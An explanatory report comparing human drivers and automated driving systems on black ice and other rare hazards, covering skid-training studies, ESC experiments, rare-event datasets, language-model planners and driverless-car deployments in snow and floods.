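The best-known experiment on loss of control used a large simulator at the University of Iowa. *An empirical study of the effectiveness of electronic stability control system* (Papelis, Watson and Brown, 2010) reports that 120 people drove through three situations designed to make them lose control. The Auto Channel's *University of Iowa Automotive Safety Study Finds 34% More Drivers Maintain Control* (2004) lists these as another vehicle entering the driver's path, a curve and a gust of wind. WardsAuto's *New study confirms ESC effectiveness* adds that half of the participants drove a simulated Ford Expedition and half an Oldsmobile Intrigue, and that half of the participants had electronic stability control (ESC) switched on.

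In the published results, 95% of drivers kept control with ESC, compared with 70% without it. The "34% more" in the headline is a relative figure, though it can sound as if a third of all drivers benefited.

Most drivers coped without electronic stability control (ESC). But ESC prevented five out of six losses of control without adding any grip, so most of the cars that drivers lost control of were still recoverable. The benefit on real roads is probably smaller. *Effects of experience and electronic stability control on low friction collision avoidance* (Markkula, Benderius and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of crash statistics in which ESC prevented about 40% of crashes involving loss of control. Real crashes include cars that enter a bend too fast for any system to save. The two largest suppliers of ESC had also formed a coalition that promoted the Iowa results, though the later journal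 paper reports much the same effect.

Markkula and colleagues' own experiment is closer to black ice. They had 48 truck drivers drive a moving simulator along a winter highway at 80 km/h. A car overtook, pulled in and braked for no apparent reason. Just before this, the friction coefficient (μ) fell from 0.7 to 0.25, although the road looked the same. The car braked at 0.35g, harder than the truck could brake on that surface. With a gap of 1.5 seconds, a driver using all the available grip would have had to start braking within about 0.2 seconds to stop in time, so steering was the only practical way to avoid a collision.

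The 20 novices, most of whom had only just qualified to drive heavy trucks, collided more often than the 28 experienced drivers, mainly because they began to steer later. Markkula and colleagues suggest that the novices may not have expected to steer at all. This seems to conflict with a 1986 experiment, cited in a report by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, in which novices and experienced drivers reacted equally fast to sudden obstacles. The two findings are consistent if experience does little to shorten reaction time but helps drivers decide on the right manoeuvre.

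Twenty-four of the drivers then repeated the exercise 12 times, half of them with ESC, knowing that they might have to swerve. ESC now reliably reduced skidding and loss of control, but Markkula and colleagues aren't sure that this benefit carries over to drivers who don't expect to swerve. The same doubt applies to drivers who have shown good control on a skid pad, since they knew a skid was coming.

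### Does skid training prevent crashes?

People may be bad at skids because they have so few of them. Norway tried giving learners practice in 1979, when it introduced courses on slippery roads and on driving in the dark, in two phases. *Phase 2 in the Driver Education* (Glad, 1988) measured the courses' effect on learners' accident risk. The first-phase courses had no effect. In the second phase, the slippery-road course raised the risk for a couple of years and the course on driving in the dark lowered it, both only among men.

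Christensen and Glad (1996) found a similar result for drivers of heavy vehicles. They compared trained and untrained drivers in three ways, and all three comparisons pointed to more accidents after the course, but only one was statistically significant. They concluded that the increase was uncertain, but that there was clearly no reduction.

Finland made a skid course compulsory in 1990. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety* describes a survey of 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had qualified the year before the change. About three-quarters replied. The course had no effect on accidents on slippery roads, for men or for women. The sample is much larger than in most studies of driver training, but the two groups drove in partly different winters and reported their own accidents.

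The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) opposes all special skill training, including skid recovery and emergency swerving, in basic and advanced courses. It lists Finland among the countries where skid training increased crashes. The survey does not support this, though the federation may have had another study in mind. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of six studies of such training, in which every type of course was followed by more crashes, from 12% more for car drivers to 45% more for ambulance drivers.

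Careful people may be more likely to take skid courses, so an American trial chose at random who would be offered one. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, followed 2,976 teenagers who had finished basic driver training in Maryland. They offered about half of them a free 90-minute course in a car with hydraulic supports, which lift the frame so that the tyres lose grip at only 10 to 20 mph. Over about the next two years, each group had 100 police-reported crashes, a rate of 8.7 per 100,000 days for those offered the course and 8.6 for the others.

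The trial couldn't have detected even a large benefit. Only 16% of the people offered the course completed it, and 1.4% of the others took it anyway. If the course had halved the crash rate of everyone who took it, the rate for the group offered it would have been only about 7% lower than for the other group. The margin of error ran from 24% fewer crashes to 34% more. Farmer and Wells therefore say that their data don't rule out a benefit. The trial also counted crashes of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with skids.

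### Is overconfidence to blame?

The usual explanation for the Norwegian result is that the course made young men overconfident. *Differensiert føreropplæring* (Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg, 2008) recounts Glad's version, in which training that stressed car control led men to overrate their skill and become less wary of slippery roads.

According to the International Road Federation, Gregersen randomly assigned learners to one of two half-hour lessons in emergency braking and avoidance. One lesson tried to make them as skilled as possible, and the other tried to show them how limited and unpredictable their skill was. A week later, the first group rated their own ability higher, but the two groups performed equally well. According to SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, skid courses are too short to make the right actions automatic, and some of those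 actions are counterintuitive. A driver may therefore remember learning to control a skid long after losing the ability to do it.

It is less certain that confidence leads to crashes. Finnish drivers who took the course were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads, yet they had no more accidents than drivers who had not taken it. The researchers argue that safety depends on how drivers use their skills, and that confidence is not dangerous in itself.

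Trained drivers may also spend more time on slippery roads. SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?* says that people who have taken skid-prevention courses seem less inclined to avoid slippery conditions. Suppose a course makes a driver 10% less likely to crash per icy kilometre, but the driver then covers 20% more icy kilometres. The driver would have 8% more crashes on ice, despite the lower risk per kilometre. The same course would be worth taking for someone who has to drive to work in January whatever the weather.

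### The case for teaching people about skids

Courses do seem to improve drivers' handling skills. Farmer and Wells cite a 2013 review of eight studies of advanced car-control programmes, which found that these skills improved but crash rates did not. OSU-OKC's *SkidSUV Training* argues that a skid at 60 mph is over before the learner can take anything in, and that practising at low speed gives the instructor time to explain each mistake. This makes sense as a teaching method, but the college is advertising its own course, and timing learned at 15 mph may not be right at 50 mph.

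Newer courses put less weight on recovery. They let learners lose control to show them how little speed it takes, then teach them to spot the danger early. The International Road Federation supports this approach, although it opposes skid training. It cites research in which practice at perceiving hazards made drivers take fewer risks, while practice at car control made them take more. *Review of the Literature on Driver Education Evaluation* (Lonero and Mayhew, 2010) also reports some safety benefits from second-stage courses for people who already have a licence, in a limited range of evaluations.

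There is no strong evidence for the newer courses either. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg compared 98 Norwegian learners on a track course tailored to their attitudes with 71 on the ordinary course. Confidence rose after both courses. Those on the new course said they kept a three-second gap more often, which is a useful habit on ice. Their risk of an accident on slippery roads was 28% higher per kilometre, but the margin of error ran from 29% lower to 84% higher, too wide to show whether the course raised or lowered the risk.

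Drivers may learn more from ordinary driving than from any of these courses. TØI, the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics, surveyed about 23,000 drivers aged 18 to 20 and found that their accident risk halved in the first nine or ten months. They can't have had many skids in that time, so it's more likely that they learned to look further ahead and choose a better speed.

### Slowing down before the ice

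A driver who slows down in time may never need to recover from a skid. On the icy bend with a 100 m radius, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h for 200 m avoids the skid and adds only about ten seconds to the trip.

Drivers have many clues that a road may be icy, even when they can't see the ice. Trafiko, a Swedish driver-training site, tells learners to expect patches of ice when the temperature is near zero, especially in dips and shade and near bridges, and to watch for the first frost of autumn. A driver may also notice frost on parked cars, see the car in front twitch, or remember sliding at the same bend last winter. Country drivers use the same kind of knowledge when they slow down where deer usually cross.

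SWOV reports that young drivers leave smaller safety margins than experienced ones when their view is blocked. Lonero and Mayhew cite a study of young drivers' crashes in which the most prominent errors included driving too fast for the conditions and failing to adjust for wet roads. Clear ice can surprise even experienced drivers, because it looks like a wet road to human eyes too.

Drivers also have to slow down more on ice than most people would guess. A driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 65 m to stop on dry asphalt. To stop in the same distance on ice, the driver has to slow to about 36 km/h. At 60 km/h, which may feel careful, the driver needs about 167 m to stop on ice.

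This makes crash statistics for icy roads hard to read. If a share c of crashes and a share k of all driving happen on ice, the risk per kilometre on ice, relative to other roads, is

[c/(1 − c)] / [k/(1 − k)]

For example, if 2% of driving and 10% of crashes happened on ice, the relative risk would be 5.4. But that ratio would already reflect drivers' precautions. The most nervous drivers stay at home and many of the rest slow down, so the ratio understates how dangerous ice is to someone who hasn't noticed it. It also doesn't measure how well drivers recover from skids, because a region could have a low ratio either because its drivers are good at countersteering or because they rarely need to do it.

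### Drivers and automated systems, stage by stage

The table compares an average driver, an expert (such as a rally driver who trains on ice) and an automated system. The entries come from different tests, so none compares a person and a self-driving car on the same patch of ice. A dagger (†) marks an entry that was inferred or calculated rather than tested directly.

| Stage | Average driver | Expert | Automated system |
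|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Knows about frost, shade and bridges but acts on it unevenly† | Uses the same clues and leaves a bigger margin† | Can combine forecasts, maps and warnings from other cars† |
| Detection | Feels lighter steering or rotation, often late† | Notices smaller changes† | Software on a model racing car detected every slip, 0.4 to 0.6 s from the onset visible on video |
| Response time | About 1.5 s when surprised† | Shorter, because the right action is automatic† | Once commanded, steering responds in about 0.03 s on a driverless race car and 0.14 s on a production car |
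| Control | In the Iowa simulator, 30% lost control without ESC and 5% with it | Can hold a long drift, but usually knows it is coming† | Holds planned drifts on asphalt; in simulation, a network recovered a model car from 109 of 294 skids |
| Learning from one experience | Remembers the place, but other drivers learn nothing† | Adds one more skid to a great many† | One recording can help a whole fleet, if engineers find it and retraining works† |

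The automated system's clearest advantage is its response time, but this advantage is smaller than the speed of the steering suggests, because the software has to detect a slip before correcting it. The pendulum model implies that cutting the delay from 0.7 to 0.2 seconds would turn a correction that makes the skid worse into one that stops it. But a person in a modern car already has much of this advantage, since ESC reacts for the driver. A fair comparison is therefore with drivers who have ESC, and their 5% in the Iowa study leaves less room for improvement than the 30% for drivers without it.

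Whether a human or an automated car is better at anticipating ice probably depends on the road. A driver who has spent 20 winters in the same valley knows which bend freezes first, while an automated car in its first winter there lacks that information. On a road that is new to the driver but not to the fleet, the car may well have better information. An expert would probably control a deep skid better than either an ordinary driver or an automated car, but very few of the drivers a driverless taxi replaces are experts.

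## Can simulation and reasoning models make up for missing experience?

A driver who has never skidded on a bridge can still know, from a handbook or a parent, that bridges freeze first. Developers can also prepare a car for events it hasn't encountered on the road. They can search old recordings for rare events and simulate events that nobody recorded. More recently, they have begun to build planners on language models, which have learned the kind of knowledge found in a driver's handbook from text.

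### Searching old recordings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built the dataset of rare events that Keskar and colleagues used. The dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours (the paper gives 12, which doesn't match its clip count). Each clip includes video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a simple route instruction, but no lidar data.

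To find the clips, Waymo's engineers wrote rules that search the labels its software had already attached to the recordings, such as the type and path of every object. Some rules look for cyclists losing control, others for animals on the road. The engineers also had Gemini, Google's multimodal language model, search for unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,100. Keskar and colleagues quote a figure ten times lower, 0.003%, from Waymo's description of the dataset, but only the 0.03% comes with a calculation.

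Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles in that time. These events are uncommon, but far more frequent than the hazards in Koopman's pessimistic example, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles.

This kind of search also finds only what the labels describe. Waymo's rules list flooded and badly damaged roads but not ice. Engineers could search for wheel slip instead, but that would miss ice that cars crossed too gently to slip.

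*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of 20,000 clips, about 105 hours, from the self-driving company Motional. Gemini rated the difficulty of each candidate clip using front-camera footage, and human experts confirmed 82% of those it rated as hard. A clip qualified only if something unusual had made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking. This rule sensibly excludes a deer grazing far from the road, but it would also exclude most black ice, because a car that doesn't detect the ice doesn't slow down for it.

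### How raters score a planned path

Waymo hired raters to judge what a car should do in each of its clips. They chose the moment when the car had to make a decision. A prediction model then proposed up to 64 paths, and the raters scored three of them. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths had to score 6 or more.

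A new planner earns the score s of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Otherwise its score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, using the larger of the forward and sideways ratios. Above 40 km/h, the permitted distances are 4 m forwards and 1 m sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after five. The planner gets its best score against any of the three rated paths. The final score is the average of the scores at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

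These distances allow a lot of error for an emergency. If the top-rated path stops 5 m short of a deer, a planner whose path goes 7 m further would hit the deer but can still get full marks.

Waymo's baseline, a version of Gemini trained on the dataset, scored 7.53. The best system that Xu and colleagues discuss, Poutine, scored 7.99, partly because its developers used the raters' score as the reward in training. Keskar and colleagues' planner made almost no use of its images and scored 7.34 even when they were blank, only about 0.65 points below Poutine.

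The choice of moment may explain part of this. Waymo told its raters to pick a moment when the recorded car had already begun to act, so a planner that receives the car's recent motion can detect that the car was braking, even if it can't identify the reason.

### Replaying and changing a recorded drive

All these tests are open-loop, meaning the planner produces a path but the car never follows it. A closed-loop simulator moves the car along the planned path and feeds the result back to the planner, which then makes its next decision.

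The simplest way to build a simulation is to replay a recorded drive with new software in control of the car. But the other road users in the recording don't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may run into the car it controls. In the roadworks simulations of Ghosh and colleagues, one learned planner was involved in collisions in 51.8% of runs when other traffic replayed its recorded motion, and in 39.1% when the other cars could respond. The lower rate is still very high, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the simulated traffic.

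Their method can also draw rare events from ordinary dashcams, which record far more roads than any test fleet. A single dashcam gives no reliable scale, so a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. The software solves this by matching the video with Google Street View images whose positions are known. On a dataset with accurate measurements, the typical error in the car's recovered position was within 10 cm, although the whole scene could be several metres out of place on the map.

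Ghosh and colleagues selected their scenes by replaying the human driver's own path in each reconstruction. The driver had completed the trip without an incident, so any collision or departure from the road in the replay probably meant that the reconstruction was wrong. Nearly half of the 4,244 scenes failed this check, though it is strict and probably rejected some good ones.

Once a recorded drive runs in a simulator, engineers can change it. If a deer stood on the verge while the car went by, they can make it bolt and vary when it starts, its speed, the car's speed and the friction coefficient (μ). With 20 values for each of these four quantities, there are 160,000 versions. A search program can measure how close the car came to the deer in each run, then adjust the values to bring them closer together. This usually finds failures much faster than trying versions at random, but it won't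 find failures involving a second deer unless somebody thought of adding one.

### Making danger common without distorting the risk

A simulator can produce ice in half of its runs, but the crash rate in those runs then says little about real roads. Engineers can correct for this. If a situation has probability p on real roads and q in the simulator, they count each crash in that situation as

w = p/q

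crashes. The average over all runs is then an unbiased estimate of the real rate, because q × (p/q) = p.

Suppose ice covers one road segment in 10,000, and a car crashes on 1% of icy segments and nowhere else. Its true rate is one crash per million segments. If 5,000 of 10,000 simulated segments are icy, the car crashes about 50 times. Ice is only 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, times as common on the real road as in the simulation, so each crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash. The total is 0.01 crashes in 10,000 segments, which is again one per million. Without the extra ice, the simulator would need about 50 million segments to produce 50 crashes. Liu and Feng's dense deep reinforcement learning also saves effort by concentrating on the critical moments.

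The correction is only as accurate as p, which has to be measured on real roads. If ice is ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the estimated crash rate will be ten times too low. The correction also can't fix errors in the simulated physics. A simulated car whose tyres grip too well on ice will crash too rarely, and changing the weights won't reveal the error.

Developers need a similar correction when they train a network on data in which dangerous events are much more common than on real roads. If half of the training runs include ice, the network may treat nearly every wet-looking road as frozen and drive far too slowly in summer rain.

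### Does a realistic picture of ice come with realistic tyres?

A world model is a neural network that simulates how a scene would look and develop. Developers hope to use such models to produce scenes that no fleet has filmed. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them, GAIA-1 and DriveDreamer-2, as able to generate rare hazards on request for testing and training.

*UniUGP* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that includes a world model. The world model, which is built from a general video generator, takes the latest camera images, the system's internal summary of the scene and a planned path, and generates a video of what the camera would see if the car followed that path. On a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, it scored 7.4, compared with 7.5 for the best earlier system listed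 (lower is better).

That measure compares visual features and doesn't test whether the motion is physically possible. The model also takes the planned path as an input. If the path takes an icy bend much too fast, the video will presumably still show the view from a car that stays in its lane, and a planner trained on such videos would learn to treat that speed as safe.

More video may not teach a world model how cars skid, because video doesn't record the friction coefficient. A sensible solution is to have a tyre model calculate the car's path as it slides and the world model generate what the cameras would see along the way. Ilie and colleagues' work on skid recovery suggests that simulating realistic tyres takes little computing power.

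Generated pictures are also a doubtful source of training data for an ice detector. Most photographs labeled "icy road" probably show ice that is easy to see. A generator trained on them will tend to draw white or glittering ice, and the detector will learn to recognize that kind of ice.

The main problem in simulating deer is their behaviour. A general video generator may have been trained on footage of more deer than any fleet has recorded, but much of that footage probably came from nature films, which don't show deer standing in headlights. The generated deer could look real and still cross the road too predictably. Traffic simulators can use a simple rule for how cars keep their distance from the car in front, but there is no comparable rule for a frightened deer. Developers could film real deer at roadsides, count how often they freeze, turn back or follow one another, and check whether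 generated deer do so equally often.

### From image to explanation to path

Some newer planners describe the scene in words before or while they choose a path. One example from Lu and colleagues is a wide, sunny city street with roadworks some way ahead and little traffic.

Like Alpamayo 1, the system turns the images into lists of numbers and uses a language model, here with 3 billion parameters, to generate an explanation from them. The explanation includes the workers and cones, the potential danger of the area, the car's straight path so far and the conclusion that it should slow down. A second network then starts with a random path and refines it, exchanging information with the language model at every layer. Finally, the world model can generate a video of the next few seconds, though a car with limited computing power can skip this step.

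A version trained without video generation missed the roadworks and recommended driving on steadily, as did GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. Lu and colleagues think that learning to predict video makes the system attend to distant objects, because they will soon fill the picture.

One hand-picked example proves little, but the average results are consistent with it. On the researchers' own test of rare scenes, the full system's path was on average 1.45 m from the recorded one at three seconds. The error rose to 1.58 m without the written reasoning and to 1.72 m without video generation. Video generation, which teaches the system to predict what happens next, therefore reduced the error about twice as much as written reasoning did.

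Tang and colleagues' system, HERMES, uses separate models to interpret the scene and plan the car's path. A large language model in the cloud writes a description of the scene, a risk level, a manoeuvre, a short plan and the reason for it. A second model turns this text into numbers, and a much smaller network combines them with the camera images and the car's recent motion to plan a path.

### What the reasoning systems score

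The table lists results for four systems. They were tested in different ways, so scores can be compared only within a row. The nuVLA system is Huang and colleagues' own planner, and its planning score runs from 0 to 100.

| System | Result | Comparison | Time to plan a path | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERMES | 7.39 on Waymo's rater score | 7.17 for the best of four chosen rivals | Not reported | One consumer graphics card |
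| UniUGP | 1.45 m path error | 1.94 m for a general model with 72 billion parameters | Not reported | 64 data-centre processors, 10 million training steps |
| nuVLA | 73.1 on the planning score | 65.0 for the same planner without reasoning labels | 202 ms, for a version with fewer kinds of label | Eight data-centre processors |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.5 on the same planning score | 59.1 for AutoVLA, which had trained on the dataset | 717 ms, or 151 ms after Li and colleagues' changes | Not reported |

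Tang and colleagues describe HERMES as the best of the current methods, but its score is below Waymo's own baseline and only 0.05 above the planner with blank images. The comparison may be unreliable, however, because Tang and colleagues list AutoVLA at 6.94, while Xu and colleagues give it 7.56. The two papers may have used different versions of AutoVLA, but if the scoring has changed, the older results can't be compared with HERMES's score.

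Tang and colleagues also used Waymo's validation clips to test HERMES without some of its parts. Removing the text lowered the score from 6.81 to 6.21, while removing the car's recent motion lowered it to 5.51. Even the smaller drop may overstate how much the language model helps, because people had checked and corrected the text for those clips, and a car on the road would have to use it unchecked.

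The nuVLA result is the most convincing. Huang and colleagues trained the same planner on the same clips with and without reasoning labels, so the 8-point gain came from the labels alone. The labels covered where things were, why the driver acted as they did, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. In the main test, nuVLA wrote no explanations while planning. Another version, trained to write its reasoning first, scored 70.2 and took 1,712 ms, compared with 70.9 and 202 ms for the equivalent version that planned directly.

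At 90 km/h, a car travels 43 m in the longer decision time and 5 m in the shorter. The deer in the earlier example, which bolts from 5 m away, would be in the lane before the slower version finished its first decision. Reasoning therefore seems more useful for training a planner than for making decisions in an emergency.

Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 did worst on this test, but it was the only planner that had not trained on Motional's data. Similarity to the recorded drive counts for half of the driving-quality score and accounts for most of the gap between Alpamayo and AutoVLA. Alpamayo avoided collisions about as well as two of the planners that had trained on the data. Its score is better evidence of how poorly these systems transfer from one company's cars to another's than of how safely it drives.

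### Can common sense replace experience?

Yu and colleagues, who see reasoning as the main bottleneck, divide driving into three levels: sensing and controlling the car, responding to other road users, and understanding people and social rules. They believe current systems have the basics of the first two and fall short mainly on the third. On this view, recording more miles is a slow way to acquire knowledge that people have already written down. Black ice on a bridge is rare in driving video, but many handbooks warn about it, so a language model may have learned about the danger from text without any recordings of ice.

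This is a good argument for some kinds of rare event, but general knowledge doesn't seem to be enough for driving. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about driving scenes, only 4% of its numerical answers about positions and distances fell within a set tolerance. It judged the consequences of alternative actions correctly 38% of the time. A much smaller model, trained on 167,000 questions and answers from the dataset, reached 37% on the numerical questions and 83% on the consequences. Newer general models may do better, but here the small model learned things from driving examples that the large one had not learned from text.

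Relevant examples still matter. When Huang and colleagues limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, nuVLA's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. They point out that this also left fewer clips overall, which may partly explain the fall.

The explanation a planner writes may not be the real reason for the path it chooses. In both *nuReasoning* and *UniUGP*, language models wrote the training explanations after seeing what the car did next, and people then corrected the explanations. The planner therefore learns to give plausible reasons for a known action, which is different from working out what to do. UniUGP's training adds three errors, for the text, the path and the video, none of which measures whether the text agrees with the path. The system could write that it should slow down and still plan to continue at full speed.

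Developers could test whether a driving system's explanation affects its path by replacing "workers ahead" with "road clear" in the explanation and checking whether the path changes. One such system, UniUGP, adjusts its path to outside instructions, so words can influence it, but it may make less use of its own explanation.

All of the results in the table also come from open-loop tests, so they don't show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes, or what happens when a driver behind reacts to its braking. Across 19 entries on Waymo's test, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between two open-loop measures, the raters' score and the distance from the recorded path. They chose open-loop testing because realistic sensor simulation takes too many resources, which is understandable for a public competition but not a reason to trust the ranking.

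Black ice is a problem at Yu and colleagues' lowest level, and reasoning can't recover a signal that the sensors missed. It can only use other clues that the system receives. The language model in HERMES gets camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, but not the air temperature. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, HERMES plans a cautious path along a very dark residential street with wet pavement, and they mention reduced friction as one reason for caution. If the water had frozen, the images could have looked the same, and HERMES would probably have planned the same path.

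A human driver would glance at the thermometer. Developers could easily add the temperature, the forecast and any warnings from other cars to the language model's input. Slow reasoning would be less of a problem here, because the model only has to choose a speed for the next kilometre. Developers could test this by giving the model the same picture of a wet bridge twice, once with a temperature of 8 °C and once with −2 °C. A useful model would choose a much lower speed at −2 °C, but would not slow down for a dry bridge at the same temperature.

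## How have driverless cars fared in ice, snow and floods?

Companies have dealt with ice mainly by putting a person at the wheel or stopping the service, so driverless cars have a very short public record on slippery roads. The evidence about flooded roads is much better, because several Waymo cars drove into them in 2026.

### Waymo's winters

In July 2025, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told Boston officials that the company had "not yet validated" its system for fully driverless operation in snow, including snow on the ground. The Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver* quotes him and explains that validation means checking whether the cars have learned what the company trained them to do.

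Waymo's cars arrived in Denver that September, but the city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. Metzger, writing in the Denver newspaper Westword, says the cars hardly encountered any winter weather there. Fish (2026) reports in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that Waymo said it could rely on data from snowier places. Hunt (2026) describes footage from six locations, including a lightly dusted, freshly ploughed street in Philadelphia and rougher roads in New York and Detroit. Waymo also worked that winter on problems that had little to do with grip, such as charging batteries in the cold and finding somewhere to drop passengers when a snowbank lined the kerb.

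Waymo was still validating its newest system in winter weather, according to its posts about Minneapolis (Waymo, 2025) and Boston (Waymo, 2026). KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company was testing that system, with a safety driver, in the snow in Truckee, in California's Sierra Nevada.

Waymo opened its Denver service to the public on 1 September 2026. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, according to TNW, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served. In its winter plans, published on 5 November and quoted in Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026), Waymo said it validates its system in snowy cities "with trained human drivers behind the wheel". It will limit or pause the service, possibly for "hours or even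 days", if the weather goes beyond what it has validated. Later that month, Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reported that Waymo was still testing its cars in snow.

As of early December, there seems to be no public report of a Waymo car carrying a passenger through snow or over ice in Denver, though the company may have had the opportunity. Denver7's *Douglas County sees first snowfall of the year*, undated but apparently from this autumn, describes ploughs going out at 2 a.m. just south of the city, with another storm due in a couple of days. It isn't clear whether Waymo's cars kept operating.

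### What Fairbanks can test

Waymo's other winter project is in Alaska, where it planned closed-course tests and data collection in heavy snow. Residents and officials had little warning before testing began, Herbert (2026) reported for the Fairbanks radio station KUAC in *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* A resident saw two of the cars near the airport on 14 November. A Waymo spokesman told KUAC that a specialist would be at the wheel, according to an excerpt from the station's report on the opinion site RedState.

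Fairbanks gets only about five feet of snow in an average winter, less than Buffalo, New York, where Waymo tested in 2023–24. But snow covers the ground for about half the year, and on the shortest day the sun is up for less than four hours. In a 2022 study cited by Alaska News, exhaust condensing in cold air produced "ghost" objects in lidar data. At about −30 °F (−34 °C), exhaust freezes into ice fog.

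Fairbanks may be a poor place to study black ice, however, because it stays frozen for months, so snow melts and refreezes less often. Ice also tends to be less slippery in deep cold. Denver's sunny days and freezing nights are probably a harder test of whether a car can recognise a thin film of ice on bare asphalt.

### Who drives when it snows?

Other companies have made similar choices. May Mobility runs self-driving vans with a local transit agency in Eden Prairie, a suburb of Minneapolis, and had given nearly 20,000 free rides by December 2025. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026) reports that the vans drove themselves about 60% of the time. Human drivers did all the driving in a snowstorm on 9 December, and they also drive whenever the temperature is below 0 °F (−18 °C), because the sensors aren't rated for such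 cold.

The person on board most often takes over because the van can't determine its exact location. Snow can make this worse because snowbanks, unlike buildings, change shape through the winter.

Waymo began driving in Detroit with nobody at the wheel in October 2026, but only its employees could ride at first, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). Tesla is also bringing its robotaxis to the area. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) notes that Tesla uses only cameras to keep costs down, so people could eventually compare its approach with Waymo's in the same Detroit weather.

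| Place | Company | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | Waymo | The system, with nobody at the wheel; no known rides in snow by early December 2026 |
| Detroit | Waymo | The system, with nobody at the wheel in tests since October 2026 |
| Truckee, California | Waymo | The system, in snow, with a safety driver |
| Fairbanks, Alaska | Waymo | The system, with a specialist at the wheel |
| Eden Prairie, Minnesota | May Mobility | The system about 60% of the time, but a person in the December 2025 snowstorm |
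| Boulder, Colorado | Zoox | A person, on occasional drives from mid-November 2026 through the winter |

In every case where reports confirm that a self-driving car drove in snow, somebody was at the wheel. In February 2026, Steven Waslander, a robotics professor at the University of Toronto, said that no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions or freezing rain. He added that many winter conditions had proved "reasonably manageable" in research, which is believable for ploughed streets and light snow.

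### Into the floodwater

Like ice, floods are rare on any one street, make familiar roads dangerous and can cause cars to lose their grip. But floodwater is much easier to see than ice.

WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) describes two accidents in San Antonio, Texas. On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered high water and had to be pulled out. On 20 April, another empty car drove onto a flooded road during heavy rain, and Salado Creek swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later. Surveillance cameras in Austin also recorded Waymo cars driving onto a flooded street and stalling, which forced other drivers to go around them.

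Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the second accident. It then recalled all 3,791 cars that used its fifth- or sixth-generation system. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated all of them had the defect. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could update the software itself without anyone having to bring in a car.

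The defect was mainly in how the software decided to respond to standing water. According to NHTSA's recall report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software could allow a car "to slow and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways". A car that slows for water has presumably detected something. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) describes a more explicit letter, in which NHTSA said the software recognised the hazard and still let the car proceed.

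The car in the second accident could probably have stopped, which makes the case quite different from black ice. The road had a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). At that speed, a car needs about 42 m to stop on wet asphalt, assuming a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.5 and a response time of 0.5 seconds.

The behaviour resembles what Gerstenecker and colleagues found in their simulator, where learned planners coped fairly well when they had to slow down but badly when the road was completely blocked. Waymo hasn't said whether its planner failed for a similar reason.

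### Why depth matters

A car also needs to know how deep water is, because a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in rain. But cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface, which looks much the same over 10 cm of muddy water as over 50 cm.

Suppose a car has a mass m and a flat underside of area A at a height c above the road. In water of depth h, it pushes aside a volume A(h − c), so the load left on its tyres is about

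N = mg − ρgA(h − c)

where ρ is the density of water, 1,000 kg/m³. The tyres can resist a sideways push of at most μN. The table assumes a 2,200 kg car with an underside of 8 m², 15 cm above the road, and a μ of 0.5. The water flows at 2 m/s against the side of the car, which is 4.5 m long. The calculation ignores the wheels and any water that leaks into the car.

| Depth of water | Load left on the tyres | Greatest sideways tyre force | Push from the current |
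|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 82% | 8,800 N | 500 N |
| 30 cm | 45% | 4,900 N | 1,500 N |
| 40 cm | 9% | 1,000 N | 2,500 N |

In 30 cm of water the car easily stays in place, but in 40 cm the current carries it away, and at about 43 cm it floats. The friction coefficient of its tyres has hardly changed, but the tyres bear almost no weight, so they have little grip.

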